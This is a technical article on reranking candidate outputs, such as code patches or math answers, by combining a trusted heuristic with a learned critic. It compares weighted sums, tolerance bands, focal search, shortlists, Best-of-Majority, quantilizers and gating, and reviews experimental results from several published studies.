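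Fitting the weight directly doesn't always help. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that refitting the weights of two scores in a robot verifier improved results in some settings and worsened them in others.

### A procedure for a hybrid reranker

1. **Collect pairs from the deployed system.** Take one random pair of candidates from each of several hundred pools. Using one pair per pool keeps the measurements independent, and comparing candidates from the same pool prevents the critic from getting credit for recognising easy problems.

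2. **Rank the pairs.** The reviewers should not be the people who labelled the critic's training data. Ask them to choose even when a pair is close, or correct for the ties.

3. **Estimate the correlations.** Count how often the heuristic is right, how often the critic is right and how often the two agree, with a tied score counting as half. The sine formula converts each share into a correlation. Suppose that, over 400 pairs, the shares are 70.5%, 60% and 55%. The heuristic's correlation with true value is then 0.6, the critic's is 0.31, and the correlation between the two scorers is 0.16.

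4. **Calculate a cautious weight.** These figures give a best weight of 0.39 on standardised scores. Two standard errors below 60% is 55.1%, which lowers the critic's correlation to 0.16 and the weight to 0.11. If the critic's correlation is really 0.31, the lower weight still captures about half of the possible gain. If it is really 0.16, a weight of 0.39 is above the break-even weight, so the hybrid would do worse than the heuristic alone.

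5. **Cap the weight.** Convert it to the original units by multiplying by the heuristic's standard deviation and dividing by the critic's. With the spreads from the five-patch example, 0.39 becomes 4.0 and 0.11 becomes 1.2. The limit that protects a margin of 2 in that example is also 2, so the cautious weight passes, but the developer would have to halve the other.

6. **Track how often the critic changes the pick.** Log the heuristic's choice alongside the hybrid's, and send reviewers the cases where they differ, since the critic has no effect on the rest. If it changes 8% of picks, a random sample of 100 decisions would contain only about eight useful cases. Lower the weight if reviewers prefer the heuristic's choice more often. Any override means that the critic's range or the heuristic's units are no longer what the cap assumed.

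7. **Measure again when the system changes.** *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, warns that a calibration made on held-out runs stops being valid once developers optimise the robot's policy against the verifier. A coding agent trained to score well with its critic would have the same problem, because its new patches could exploit errors that were rare in the old pools.

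## What other rules confine the critic to close calls?

A weighted sum needs numerical critic scores with a known range, and setting its weight well takes several hundred ranked pairs. Some alternatives need less, and most of them use the heuristic to decide which candidates are eligible and the critic to choose among those.

### Tolerance bands

With a tolerance band, the system discards every candidate whose heuristic score is more than a set distance, t, below the best in the pool. It then submits the remaining candidate that the critic scores highest. In the five-patch example, a band of 2 leaves only A and B, and the critic correctly picks B. Patch E is seven points below A, so it is excluded however highly the critic scores it.

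The pick's heuristic score is at most t below the best, so the earlier guarantee holds with t in place of λB:

u(P) ≥ u(T) − 2ε − t

Only the order of the critic's scores matters, so the developer doesn't have to clip or rescale them. A critic that can only compare candidates with one another also works here, although it couldn't be used in a weighted sum.

The heuristic's accuracy suggests how wide to make the band. If every heuristic score is within ε of the true value, the best candidate's heuristic score is at most 2ε below the highest. A band of 2ε therefore always includes the best candidate, and a perfect critic loses nothing. When ε is one point, the worst possible critic loses at most 4 points. A weighted sum with λ = 2 has the same worst case, but it can lose 1.7 points even with a perfect critic.

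Ignoring differences in heuristic score within the band is a drawback because real critics are noisy. Suppose one patch has a heuristic score of 9.0 and a critic score of 0.50, while another has 7.1 and 0.51. With a band of 2, the second patch wins. In a weighted sum with λ = 2, its critic score would have to be more than 0.95 higher than the first's to win. The edge of the band is also abrupt. If the second patch passed two fewer tests, its heuristic score would be 6.9 and it couldn't win, whatever its critic score.

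### Focal search

Path planners have used a tolerance band since 1982, when Pearl and Kim introduced focal search. A planner builds paths step by step from a start to a goal. For each partial path, it adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate is admissible (never too high), the total, f, is a lower bound on the cost of any complete path that extends the partial one.

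The standard algorithm, A*, always extends the partial path with the lowest f. Focal search lets a second scorer choose which path to extend from all those whose f is at most w times the lowest. If the lowest f is 100 and w is 1.2, every path with an f of up to 120 is eligible.

The final path costs at most w times the optimum, for the following reasons:

1. The list of partial paths always includes the beginning of an optimal path, so the lowest f is at most the optimal cost.
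2. The search accepts a complete path only if its f is at most w times the lowest f.
3. A complete path has no remaining cost to estimate, so its f is its true cost.

*Probabilistic Focal Search* (Vu Duc, Le Huu and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions: step costs and estimates can't be negative, the estimate must be admissible, and the search must reconsider a place when it finds a lower-cost path to it. The second scorer doesn't have to meet any condition, so the designer has a lot of freedom in ordering the eligible paths (Fickert, Gu and Ruml, 2022, *New Results in Bounded-Suboptimal Search*).

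A band for patches has a weaker guarantee, which includes the term 2ε, because nobody can compute a finished patch's true value the way a planner adds up the cost of a finished path. Focal search also returns a lower bound with the solution, as *Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds* (2025) describes. If the path costs 118 and the lowest f has risen to 112, the user knows that the path is at most 5.4% above the optimum, within the 20% allowed.

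Neural networks can guide a search better than simple estimates, but they sometimes overestimate, so a search that relies on them alone loses its guarantee of solution quality. *Non-Blocking Batch A\* (Technical Report)* (2022) describes a version of focal search that keeps this guarantee. A simple admissible estimate determines which nodes are close enough to the best to consider, and a network chooses among them. The admissible estimate can be zero if nothing better is available.

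*Exploiting Learned Policies in Focal Search* (Araneda, Greco and Baier, 2021) uses a network that recommends the next move. In the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, a network that is right 95% of the time has only a 7.7% chance of getting through a 50-move solution without a mistake, so following it blindly is unreliable. The paper's best methods instead extend the eligible path that has departed from the network's advice least often.

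To find out how accurate the network has to be, Araneda and colleagues built artificial advisers that were right between 70% and 100% of the time on three small puzzles. They concluded that focal search was worth using instead of weighted A*, a simpler algorithm with the same guarantee on solution quality, when the adviser was right at least 80% of the time. On one puzzle, weighted A* was still faster because it maintains one queue instead of two. They also trained a real network for the 15-puzzle that was right 87.5% of the time. With w at 2, the best versions extended about a tenth as many paths as weighted A* and took about a third of the time.

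The network helped more when the admissible estimate was crude, which matches the earlier calculation that a critic adds less to an accurate heuristic. Its advantage disappeared as w approached 1, because both algorithms must then examine nearly the same paths to prove the bound.

The guarantee limits the cost of the path but not the time needed to find it. Pearl and Kim's original version favoured paths that seemed to have the fewest steps left. Fickert and colleagues explain that such paths often have a high f, so their continuations tend to fall outside the band. The band can't widen until the lowest f rises, and the search may spend a long time extending other paths before that happens.

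Vu Duc and colleagues deal with this by making a random 30% of steps extend the path with the lowest f. This path is always in the band, so the guarantee doesn't change. The share of runs solved within the time and search limits rose from 44.3% to 83.6% on the 15-puzzle and from 58.3% to 96.4% on tours of 50 cities. On a pancake-sorting puzzle it rose only from 70.2% to 72.0%, because the band there was usually wide enough already.

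A reranker cannot stall like this, because it has every candidate and every heuristic score before it chooses.

### Shortlists

A shortlist limits the critic by rank instead of distance, letting it choose only among the heuristic's top k candidates. The developer doesn't need a meaningful scale for either score, but the critic's pick can be any distance behind the heuristic's favourite. If patch B were missing from the five-patch pool, a shortlist of two would contain A and C, and the critic would pick C, which is three points behind A.

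On average, a shortlist also wastes information. The table shows the pick's expected true value, in standard deviations above a random candidate. It uses the same normal model as before, with a pool of 20 candidates, a heuristic with a correlation of 0.6 with true value, and scorers uncorrelated with each other.

| Rule | Weak critic (ρc = 0.1) | Good critic (ρc = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic alone | 1.12 | 1.12 |
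| Critic chooses from top 2 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Critic chooses from top 4 | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| Critic chooses from top 10 | 0.61 | 1.23 |
| Critic alone | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Weighted sum, best weight | 1.14 | 1.46 |

Even a shortlist of two makes results worse unless the critic's correlation is above 0.24, whereas a weighted sum helps with any positive correlation if the critic's weight is small enough. With the good critic, the best shortlist gets a bit more than half of the gain from the best weighted sum. Shortlists and tolerance bands share the drawback of ignoring the heuristic's order among the eligible candidates. The loss is smaller when many candidates pass exactly the same tests, because the heuristic does not order those candidates.

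A fixed-length shortlist limits the effect of a large pool. The critic chooses among k candidates however large the pool is, so its mean squared error on the candidate it picks is at most k times its average mean squared error across the shortlist. R2E-Gym's chooser lacks this protection because its critic makes the shortlist.

### Best-of-Majority

Vote counts can also define a shortlist. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, analyse a method of this kind for problems with a single best answer:

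1. Sample N solutions from a language model and group them by final answer.
2. Discard every answer that makes up less than a set fraction of the samples.
3. Submit the remaining answer with the highest critic score, averaged over its group.

The aim is to keep the critic away from rare answers, which it is more likely to misjudge.

The theory puts true value on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives the best answer a value of 1. Let p be the probability that a single sample has the best answer, and let e be the critic's root-mean-square error over the language model's samples. The loss is how far the submitted answer falls short of the best one. Di and colleagues derive the following worst cases, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors:

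| Method | Worst-case loss | Effect of more samples |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | A constant, even with a perfect critic | Doesn't help |
| Best-of-N, with N above 1/p | At least e√N, up to a constant | Makes it worse |
| Best-of-Majority, with enough samples | e/√p, plus the critic's error on the best answer | Doesn't hurt |

Voting fails when a bad answer is more common than the best one, and extra samples only make the wrong result more certain. Multiplying each answer's votes by its critic score doesn't fix this, because even with a perfect critic, an answer that scores half as high as the best one but appears four times as often still wins.

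Best-of-N again has √N growth, because a larger pool contains rarer answers. Suppose the critic is off by Δ on an answer that makes up a fraction q of the samples. That answer alone adds qΔ² to the mean squared error, so Δ can be at most e/√q, which is larger for rarer answers.

The frequency threshold removes these rare answers. Di and colleagues set it at three-quarters of p. With enough samples, this threshold almost certainly keeps the best answer and removes every answer less than a quarter as likely. The critic's error on any surviving answer is then at most 2e/√p. The critic scores the winner at least as high as the best answer, so the loss is at most the critic's error on the winner plus its error on the best answer.

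That limit doesn't depend on the pool size N, which affects only how well the sample frequencies match the true probabilities. The chance of a bad mismatch is at most (5/p)exp(−pN/32). When p is 0.25, this formula guarantees nothing with 100 samples, but with 2,000 it puts the chance below one in 100,000.

Di and colleagues also prove that no method can have a better worst case by more than a constant factor. Best-of-N can match this worst case when the pool size is close to 1/p, but p varies between problems and a developer doesn't know it. The ideal threshold also depends on p. If the threshold is too low, the critic's possible error grows, but if it is higher than p, the method usually discards the best answer, even with more samples.

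The experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and a 7-billion-parameter critic. Each GSM8K problem had 2,000 samples, and each problem in the other benchmarks had 500. AIME24 is a set of 30 competition problems. The table shows accuracy when the system submits one answer.

| Benchmark | Voting | Best-of-N | Threshold 0.3% | Threshold 0.5% | Threshold 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.7% | 83.6% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 86.2% |
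| MATH-500 | 86.4% | 83.6% | 86.0% | 86.8% | 87.4% |
| AIME24 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 50.0% |

On MATH-500, a threshold of 0.3% removes only the answers that appear once in 500 samples. Removing them raised best-of-N's accuracy from 83.6% to 86.0%, so many of its mistakes were one-off answers that the critic overrated. The best threshold beat voting by only one percentage point, or five problems, and nobody would have known in advance which threshold was best. On AIME24, the combination solved at most one more problem than best-of-N.

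A high threshold can reduce the number of hard problems solved. Di and colleagues also let the system submit up to ten answers and counted a problem as solved if any was right. Best-of-N then solved 22 of the 30 AIME24 problems, but the method with a 1.5% threshold solved only 18, because it had already discarded the correct answer on the others.

As the number of samples per AIME24 problem rose from 100 to 2,000, best-of-N tended to get worse, voting stayed poor, and the combination stayed fairly steady. The combination beat both other methods from 200 samples upwards.

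The method needs answers that repeat. Two correct patches for the same bug are rarely identical, so a coding agent would have to group them some other way, for example by how they behave on a set of inputs.

### Choosing at random from the top

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper, limit the critic with a trusted distribution instead of a heuristic score. A trusted distribution is a way of generating actions that rarely does serious harm, such as imitating what people usually do. A quantilizer ranks the actions from this distribution by the learned or hand-written score, then picks one at random from the top fraction q.

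MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the AI safety institute where Taylor worked, gives the main result. Expected harm is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution if q is 10%, and at most 100 times if q is 1%, because the rule makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The result holds for every kind of harm that the score leaves out, as long as harm can't be negative.

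Suppose one in 1,000 patches deletes a customer's data, and the critic scores those patches above all others. Best-of-1,000 would submit such a patch 63% of the time, while a random pick from the top 10% of the same pool would do so at most 1% of the time. Sriraman and Block's proposed repair for best-of-N works the same way.

The choice has to be random, because a rule that always picks the same action offers no protection if that action is the harmful one. Choosing at random also loses some of the benefit of a good critic. With normally distributed scores and a perfect critic, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations better than a random candidate, while the best of 100 averages 2.51 better. Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with the same limit on harm.

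The limit applies to a single decision. If each decision has a 1% chance of harm, a system that makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one harmful result. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. The trusted distribution also has to be safe to begin with. A language model that writes harmful patches 5% of the time could write them 50% of the time after a tenfold increase.

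### Groups set by a checker

A pass-or-fail checker rates all accepted answers equally and all rejected answers equally, so the answers within each group are tied. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses a critic to grade the answers within each group. Its method, HERO, does this to train a language model, not to choose between finished answers.

HERO first applies min–max scaling to the critic's scores within each group, which gives every answer a number s between 0 and 1. The reward is then

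−a + 2as for a rejected answer

1 − b + 2bs for an accepted answer

The settings a and b limit how much the critic can change an answer's reward. Answers the checker rejects get rewards from −a to a, and answers it accepts get rewards from 1 − b to 1 + b. If a + b is less than 1, the critic can't reverse the checker's verdict. The paper allows both settings to be as high as 1, so this protection depends on keeping their sum below 1.

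Suppose the critic scores two accepted answers 2 and 5, and two rejected answers 3 and 7. With a and b both set to 0.1, the accepted answers get rewards of 0.9 and 1.1, and the rejected ones get −0.1 and 0.1. The rejected answer that scored 7 gets a much lower reward than either accepted answer, even though the critic scored it highest of the four.

The training method compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those with higher rewards. If the checker rejects them all, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. HERO's grades distinguish between the rejected answers, so the model can still learn from them. HERO also gives extra weight to problems on which the critic's scores vary widely.

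Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems. Each cell in the table gives two average scores, first for four tests whose answers are easy to check, then for two whose answers are hard to check.

| Training problems | Checker alone | Critic alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 58.3, 57.1 | 56.4, 54.6 | 62.0, 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 47.4, 54.2 | 55.1, 53.7 | 56.8, 56.5 |
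| Half of each | 56.1, 58.9 | 55.1, 54.0 | 58.8, 64.1 |

HERO had the best average in every case, and also with a second base model. Most of the gain came from the grouping. Without the extra weight for varied problems, the first score in the table fell only from 62.0 to 60.8, still above the checker's 58.3. A range of 0.05 worked best on easily checked problems, while 0.1 or 0.2 was better when the checker often failed. Replacing the critic with one about ten times larger made little difference.

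In HERO, grading only the rejected answers raised the score from 59.4 to 61.4 on easily checked tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 on harder ones. These gains may not carry over to reranking. The grading is useful in training, but a reranker needs it only when the checker rejects every answer in the pool. HERO's checker also compares each answer with a known correct one, which a reranker doesn't have for a new problem.

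The rule depends on the checker being right when it accepts an answer. On a set of hard-to-check problems, Tao and colleagues found that one checker recognised only 10.1% of correct answers and another 68.4%, but at least 97% of the answers each accepted were correct. A reranker could safely put accepted answers first with either checker. Tests for patches have the opposite weakness, since many patches that pass them are bad. This makes both the critic's grading of accepted patches and its mistakes in grading them matter more.

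### Deciding when to consult the critic

A gate is a rule that determines whether to consult the critic in each case. The simplest gate opens when the heuristic's top two candidates nearly tie. This isn't enough protection by itself. In the five-patch example, A and B nearly tie, so the gate opens, and a critic choosing from the whole pool picks E.

A gate can still save money when combined with another cap. If the runner-up is outside the tolerance band, only the heuristic's top-scoring candidate is eligible, so the system can skip the critic without changing the result. The same is true of a weighted sum when the runner-up is more than λB behind.

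Saving more than this means skipping cases where the critic might have changed the pick. Bacellar (2026), in *Per-Query Gating of LLM Rerankers for Multi-Hop Retrieval*, tried to predict which of these cases are safe to skip. The system searches for the passage that completes a chain of facts, and a large language model can rerank the results for 0.02 to 0.03 cents per query and about a second of delay. A small classifier decides whether to call the model, using 27 features of the query and the initial search results, including the gap between the top two scores. Some versions also use a summary of the query's meaning.

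Bacellar tested the gate on three sets of questions, counting how often the passage appeared in the top 1, 5 or 10 results. Across the nine combinations of question set and cutoff, the gate skipped 51% of calls and lowered the success rate by an average of 1.2 percentage points. In 190 cases the skip lost a passage that the reranker would have found, and in 136 it kept one that the reranker would have lost. Only four of the nine combinations stayed within one point of always reranking, the limit that Bacellar had set in advance. On the combinations where reranking helped most, skipping the same share of calls at random lowered the success rate by 2 to 11 points, so the classifier was better than chance at choosing which calls to skip.

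A second version of the gate estimated the chance that each skip would lose the passage, then skipped the safest queries until the expected losses reached 1% of all queries. It skipped 42% of calls, but the actual losses exceeded the prediction in six of the nine combinations, averaging 1.45% against a predicted 0.83%. This is another case of the optimizer's curse. The method chose the settings that seemed to allow the most skips within the 1% limit, which favoured settings whose harm it had underestimated.

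The estimated chances of harm were about right on average, but they barely distinguished harmful skips from harmless ones. Most of the savings came from combinations where skipping was rarely harmful. An earlier version of the paper reported average savings of 73% with no loss. Bacellar withdrew that figure after a review found that the fallback had used the correct answers and that one set of questions had the wrong target passages.

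### The rules compared

| Rule | What it caps | What the developer must set | As the pool grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with a clipped critic | Drop in heuristic score, at λB | Weight and clipping limits | The cap stays the same |
| Tolerance band | Drop in heuristic score, at t | Width of the band | The cap stays the same, but the critic chooses among more candidates |
| Focal search | Cost of the final path, at w times the optimum | w and an admissible estimate | The cap stays the same, but a larger search can take much longer |
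| Shortlist | Heuristic rank, at k | Length of the list | The critic still chooses among k candidates, usually with better heuristic scores |
| Best-of-Majority | Critic's error on eligible answers | Minimum frequency | Frequencies become more accurate, and the worst case doesn't grow |
| Quantilizer | Expected harm, at 1/q times the trusted distribution's | q and the trusted distribution | The cap stays the same if q does |
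| Groups set by a checker | Movement within each group | a and b, with a sum below 1 | The critic still can't reverse a verdict, but has more answers to order in each group |
| Gate | How often the system consults the critic | Threshold for consulting it | The critic has more candidates to misjudge whenever the gate opens, unless another rule limits it |

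## What do experiments comparing heuristic, critic and hybrid selection show?

The most direct test of a hybrid would keep the candidates and the heuristic fixed, raise the critic's weight from zero and measure true value at each step. Few published experiments do this. One used a recommendation system and two used chatbots, and none used test results as the heuristic. Experiments with coding agents, text games, document search and board games provide only indirect evidence, because most compare a heuristic with a critic in one fixed role. Such comparisons can show that the critic helped, but not how much weight it should have had.

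### Results at different weights

Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Structural Gap*, describe a recommendation system built at Tencent, a Chinese internet company. It identifies each item by a short sequence of codes that runs from a broad category to a specific item. A generator predicts the sequence one code at a time, and a critic judges how well each partial sequence fits the user's history. The score of a candidate is

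log of the generator's probability + λ × log of the critic's probability

Zeng and colleagues used the score h + λc, where h is the generator's log-probability and c is the critic's score. As they raised λ from 0 to 2, recommendation quality rose and then fell. They chose λ = 0.25.

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so this critic's score has no fixed range, and even a small weight can't rule out overrides. A shortlist gives some protection because the critic scores only the partial sequences that the generator already rates among the most probable. In this kind of system, an early mistake tends to lead to later ones. In an older recommender of the same design, the generator got the third code right 77.0% of the time after a correct start and 0.6% of the time after an incorrect one.

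The generator is a trained model, so its errors are less well understood than those of a simple rule. The two chatbot studies used a heuristic closer to a vote count. It scores each answer by its average similarity to the others in the pool, which favours typical answers.

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, combined this heuristic with each of three reward models and chose among 128 answers to each prompt. They took the true values from Eurus, a more accurate reward model. They weighted the heuristic instead of the critic, trying weights from a millionth to 20. Dividing the total by that weight gives h + λc, with λ from a million down to 0.05.

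The hybrid chose better answers than the critic alone over a wide range of weights. With a tuned weight, it also beat the heuristic alone in most settings. A related study, *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025), measured the rank correlation between Eurus and each of the same three critics on the same kinds of prompt. The table shows these correlations, followed by the values of λ that Jinnai and colleagues selected.

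| Prompts | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | OASST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.38, λ = 20 | 0.50, λ = 10 | 0.39, λ = 0.05 |
| General instructions | 0.29, λ = 2 | 0.35, λ = 2 | 0.39, λ = 0.05 |
| Harmlessness | 0.09, λ = 0.5 | 0.14, λ = 0.5 | 0.37, λ = 0.05 |

For both SHP critics, the best weight rises with the critic's correlation, as the formula ρc/ρh predicts, but more steeply than that correlation alone can explain. SHP-Large's correlation is about four times as high on helpfulness as on harmlessness, but its best weight is 40 times as high. The heuristic's accuracy probably differs between the tasks too.

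Weights in different columns can't be compared, because the critics may report scores on different scales. The OASST weight of 0.05 was the smallest the researchers tried, so the best weight may be lower.

Jinnai and colleagues tuned the hybrid's weight on 1,000 prompts, but later found that ten were enough to get close to the best weight and beat the critic alone. In a separate test, the critics were trained on part of the set of labelled comparisons used to train the model that supplied the true values. The hybrid's advantage was larger with critics that matched that model less closely, and it disappeared with a critic trained on 4,000 of the comparisons.

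The choice of heuristic mattered more than the precise weight. Ichihara and colleagues also tried combining the critic with the language model's log-probability for the whole answer, a natural measure of how typical an answer is. With the two SHP critics, this hybrid won only 14% to 47% of comparisons with the critic alone, even with a tuned weight.

One reason is that the log-probability had almost no connection with quality. Its correlation with Eurus's scores was between −0.22 and 0.09, and it strongly favoured short answers. Another reason is probably that the log-probability and the critics' scores were on very different scales. Even at the largest critic weight tested (λ = 10,000), the log-probability could still outweigh the critic. For one prompt that Jinnai and colleagues examined, the log-probabilities of the 128 answers spanned more than 5,200, and a critic's scores would have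 to differ by more than 0.5 to outweigh a gap that large. The tuning picked the largest available weight for every critic and every set of prompts, which suggests that the best weight was higher still.

### Experiments that favour a small say

Jain and colleagues' rule in R2E-Gym is the closest real match to the five-patch example. Under this rule, the critic can add at most as much to a patch's score as one passed test. With 26 attempts per task, choosing by tests alone or by the critic alone solved about 42–43% of SWE-bench Verified, and the hybrid solved 51%. Each scorer alone achieved a little over a quarter of the gain that a perfect chooser would have made over a single attempt, and the hybrid achieved more than half.

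This result is better evidence for combining the scorers than for keeping the critic's weight small. The critic was about as good as the tests, which in the normal model would justify roughly equal weights on standardised scores. The critic also had more influence than a weight of 1 would give it alone, because it first removed all but its top few patches.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested something much closer to strict tie-breaking. The task was to write small programs that transform text, for instance by reformatting names or dates. A language model saw two examples of the desired output and wrote eight candidate programs. The system discarded any that failed either example. A critic then chose among the rest, which were tied on these tests. Strozzi judged whether the chosen program was correct using examples that neither model had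 seen.

On one set of 200 tasks, the critic raised the share solved from 33.5% to 42.5%. Perfect selection would have solved 44.0%. Over six random splits of the examples into visible and hidden sets, the average gain was 9.1 percentage points and the smallest was 6.5.

The entire gain came from tasks where some survivors were right and others wrong, since the choice makes no difference when they are all right or all wrong. The critic picked a correct program in 92.5% of these mixed tasks on average, compared with 53.3% for the baseline, which took a survivor without consulting the critic.

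Giving the heuristic absolute priority over the critic does no harm in this setting, because the examples are exact and a program that fails one must be wrong. Tests for real patches can be faulty, and the same rule would then sometimes discard the only correct patch.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) restricts a learned model in a different way, in a planner for self-driving cars. Its rule-based planner generates 15 possible paths, simulates each one and picks the path with the best score for safety and progress. The hybrid version, PDM-Hybrid, adds corrections from a neural network, but only to the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The table gives scores out of 100 on the nuPlan benchmark. The first column measures how well the planner drives a simulated car, and the second measures how closely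 its path matches what a human driver did.

| Planner | Driving in simulation | Match with human path |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 93 | 42 |
| Network alone | 50 | 86 |
| Rules, with the network correcting the distant part | 93 | 84 |

The hybrid kept the rules' driving score and gained nearly all of the network's ability to predict human paths. The car makes a new plan many times a second, so it rarely reaches the part of the path that the network changed. Limiting the network to that part therefore kept it from doing harm, but also from improving the driving. This isn't reranking, since the network alters a path after the rules have chosen it. But it does show that a single measure of quality can be misleading, because someone who looked only at the match with human paths would have given the network full control.

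A capped learned term may also add nothing. *Zugwise* (2026) reconstructs chess games from handwritten scoresheets, using hand-built signals to rank the possible readings. Adding a capped term from a chess engine helped in cross-validation, but on new games the estimated gain was under one percentage point, and the test did not confirm it.

Two other learned scores in the system were useful. The researchers had fixed their weights earlier, and both weights continued to work on a section of games digitised afterwards. The paper leaves open whether a different cap or a stronger engine search would help, and recommends testing any new version on games that nobody used to choose it. Without such a test, the optimizer's curse would exaggerate the benefit of whichever cap looked best.

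### Experiments in which the critic deserved more

In several experiments, the critic chose alone and clearly beat the heuristic. In one, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*) tested a language-model agent on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The agent proposed four actions at every step. The heuristic was a majority vote among the four, while the critic estimated the chance of eventual success from the situation each action would lead to.

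The researchers could copy the simulated household and try each action, so the critic could evaluate the actual result. They also tested a more practical version in which a world model predicted the result. The table shows the share of 274 tasks that the agent completed.

| How the agent chose its action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One proposal, with no selection | 54.4% |
| Majority vote | 56.9% |
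| Majority vote, unless an action finishes the task at once | 59.5% |
| Critic, with results predicted by an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Critic, with results predicted by a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic, with actual results | 70.4% |

The critic beat the vote by 13.5 percentage points when it saw the actual results of each action and by 9.5 when it saw predicted ones. Part of this gain comes from seeing what each action does, which the vote could not. When the researchers hid newly revealed objects from the critic but left the actual results otherwise unchanged, its success rate fell to 59.1%.

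This critic put only 57% of 195 pairs of actions in the right order. The researchers estimated each action's true value by playing on from it three times, and counted only pairs whose estimates differed. Three attempts give a noisy estimate, so the critic's real accuracy may be higher. The vote was an even weaker guide, improving on an unselected action by only 2.5 points. A task can also take up to 40 steps, so a small advantage at each step can add up.

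The critic was much better at ordering pairs of actions when its scores for them were far apart. It ordered 53% of pairs correctly in the half with the smallest gaps, but 71% in the quarter with the largest. It was also right about 11 of the 12 pairs where one action always led to success and the other never did. This favours a weighted sum over a tolerance band, because within the band even a tiny difference in critic scores can decide the choice.

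A second test confirmed that the critic's choices contained information that the vote's did not. Training the agent to prefer the critic's choices, using predicted results, raised its success rate without any selection from 57.1% to 65.3%. The same amount of training on the vote's choices left it at 56.9%.

Whether a critic beats majority voting can depend on the type of critic. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* compares two types on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems. With eight answers per problem, majority voting reached 66.9% accuracy, a critic that judged answers one at a time reached 62.8%, and a critic that compared them in pairs reached 75.5%.

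With the one-at-a-time critic, the share of problems with a tie for the top score rose from 56% to 93% as the pool grew from two answers to eight. A critic like this can't break ties in the heuristic, because it rarely scores one answer above all the others. The pairwise critic avoids the problem, but it needs many more calls to the model and doesn't produce the numerical score that a weighted sum requires.

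On SWE-bench Verified, the same researchers used both types in sequence. The first removed patches it judged wrong. The second compared each remaining pair twice, once in each order, and counted a win only when the two verdicts agreed. The method then selected the patch with the most wins. With eight patches per task from GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, it solved 76.4% of the tasks. A single attempt solved 67.0%, and picking a correct patch whenever one existed would have solved 79.0%.

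Increasing the votes per pair from one to three brought little improvement, from 75.5% to 76.2%. In theory, repeated votes turn any advantage over chance into near-certainty, but only if the votes' errors are independent and the critic has an advantage on every pair that matters. The errors are probably not independent, because a model that misreads a patch is likely to misread it again.

Neither experiment included a hybrid. The results show that a good pairwise critic can beat a vote on mathematics and work well on patches without a vote, but it might have done even better with vote counts or tests added. The paper also describes cases where critics did poorly, including one where a simple rule beat a weak critic and another where a critic made results worse than no selection.

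Two other studies suggest that votes remain useful once a critic is available. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a critic from examples of good reasoning. It reports that choosing by critic score from 16 answers beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The critic alone helped with small pools, but with larger ones the best method was a vote that weighted each answer by its critic score. Di and colleagues showed that such a vote can still fail when a bad answer is much more common than the best one.

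*RTLC* (2026) let a critic overrule a majority vote. A language model gave several verdicts on each item in JudgeBench, a test of how well models judge answers. The same model then read all the verdicts and wrote a final one. The final verdict differed from the majority on 24 items and was right on 18 of them, so the critic got at least 12 more items right than the vote did. With so few cases, the critic's true success rate on disagreements could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 90%. Still, checking only the disagreements is an efficient way to find out whether a critic should have more weight.

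Document search systems often give the learned score most of the weight. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Meng and Ilvovsky, 2026) describes a system that finds passages to answer questions in a conversation. The heuristic combined the rankings from two search methods, and a learned reranker then scored the top 100 passages. The final score was 15% heuristic and 85% reranker, which corresponds to a λ of about 5.7. Adding the reranker raised ranking quality in the top five results from 0.467 to 0.490, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system placed third among 38 teams in the competition.

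The reranker's 85% weight may greatly understate its influence. The heuristic adds 1/(10 + rank) from each of the two search methods, so no passage can score more than 2/11, or about 0.18. Meng and Ilvovsky describe no rescaling of the scores before mixing. If there was none, the heuristic could move the final score by at most 0.027, and a difference of about 0.032 in the reranker's score would outweigh it. The heuristic, which is the trusted score, would then break near-ties between the reranker's highest-scoring passages, reversing the usual roles.

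Meng and Ilvovsky chose the weight using the same questions they used to measure the gain, and reported no results for other weights. The 0.023 improvement is therefore the combined effect of the reranker and the mixing. Reranking 500 to 1,000 passages instead of 100 could make results worse, which they attribute to near-duplicates and misleading passages in the larger pool.

Two famous game-playing programs began as hybrids and later dropped the older method. One is AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that AlphaGo judged positions with both a neural network trained to predict the winner and the older method, rollouts, which are fast games played to the end using a simple rule for choosing moves. An equal mix of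 the two worked best, winning at least 95% of games against the other versions. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no rollouts and beat the earlier program by 100 games to 0, although it had many other improvements.

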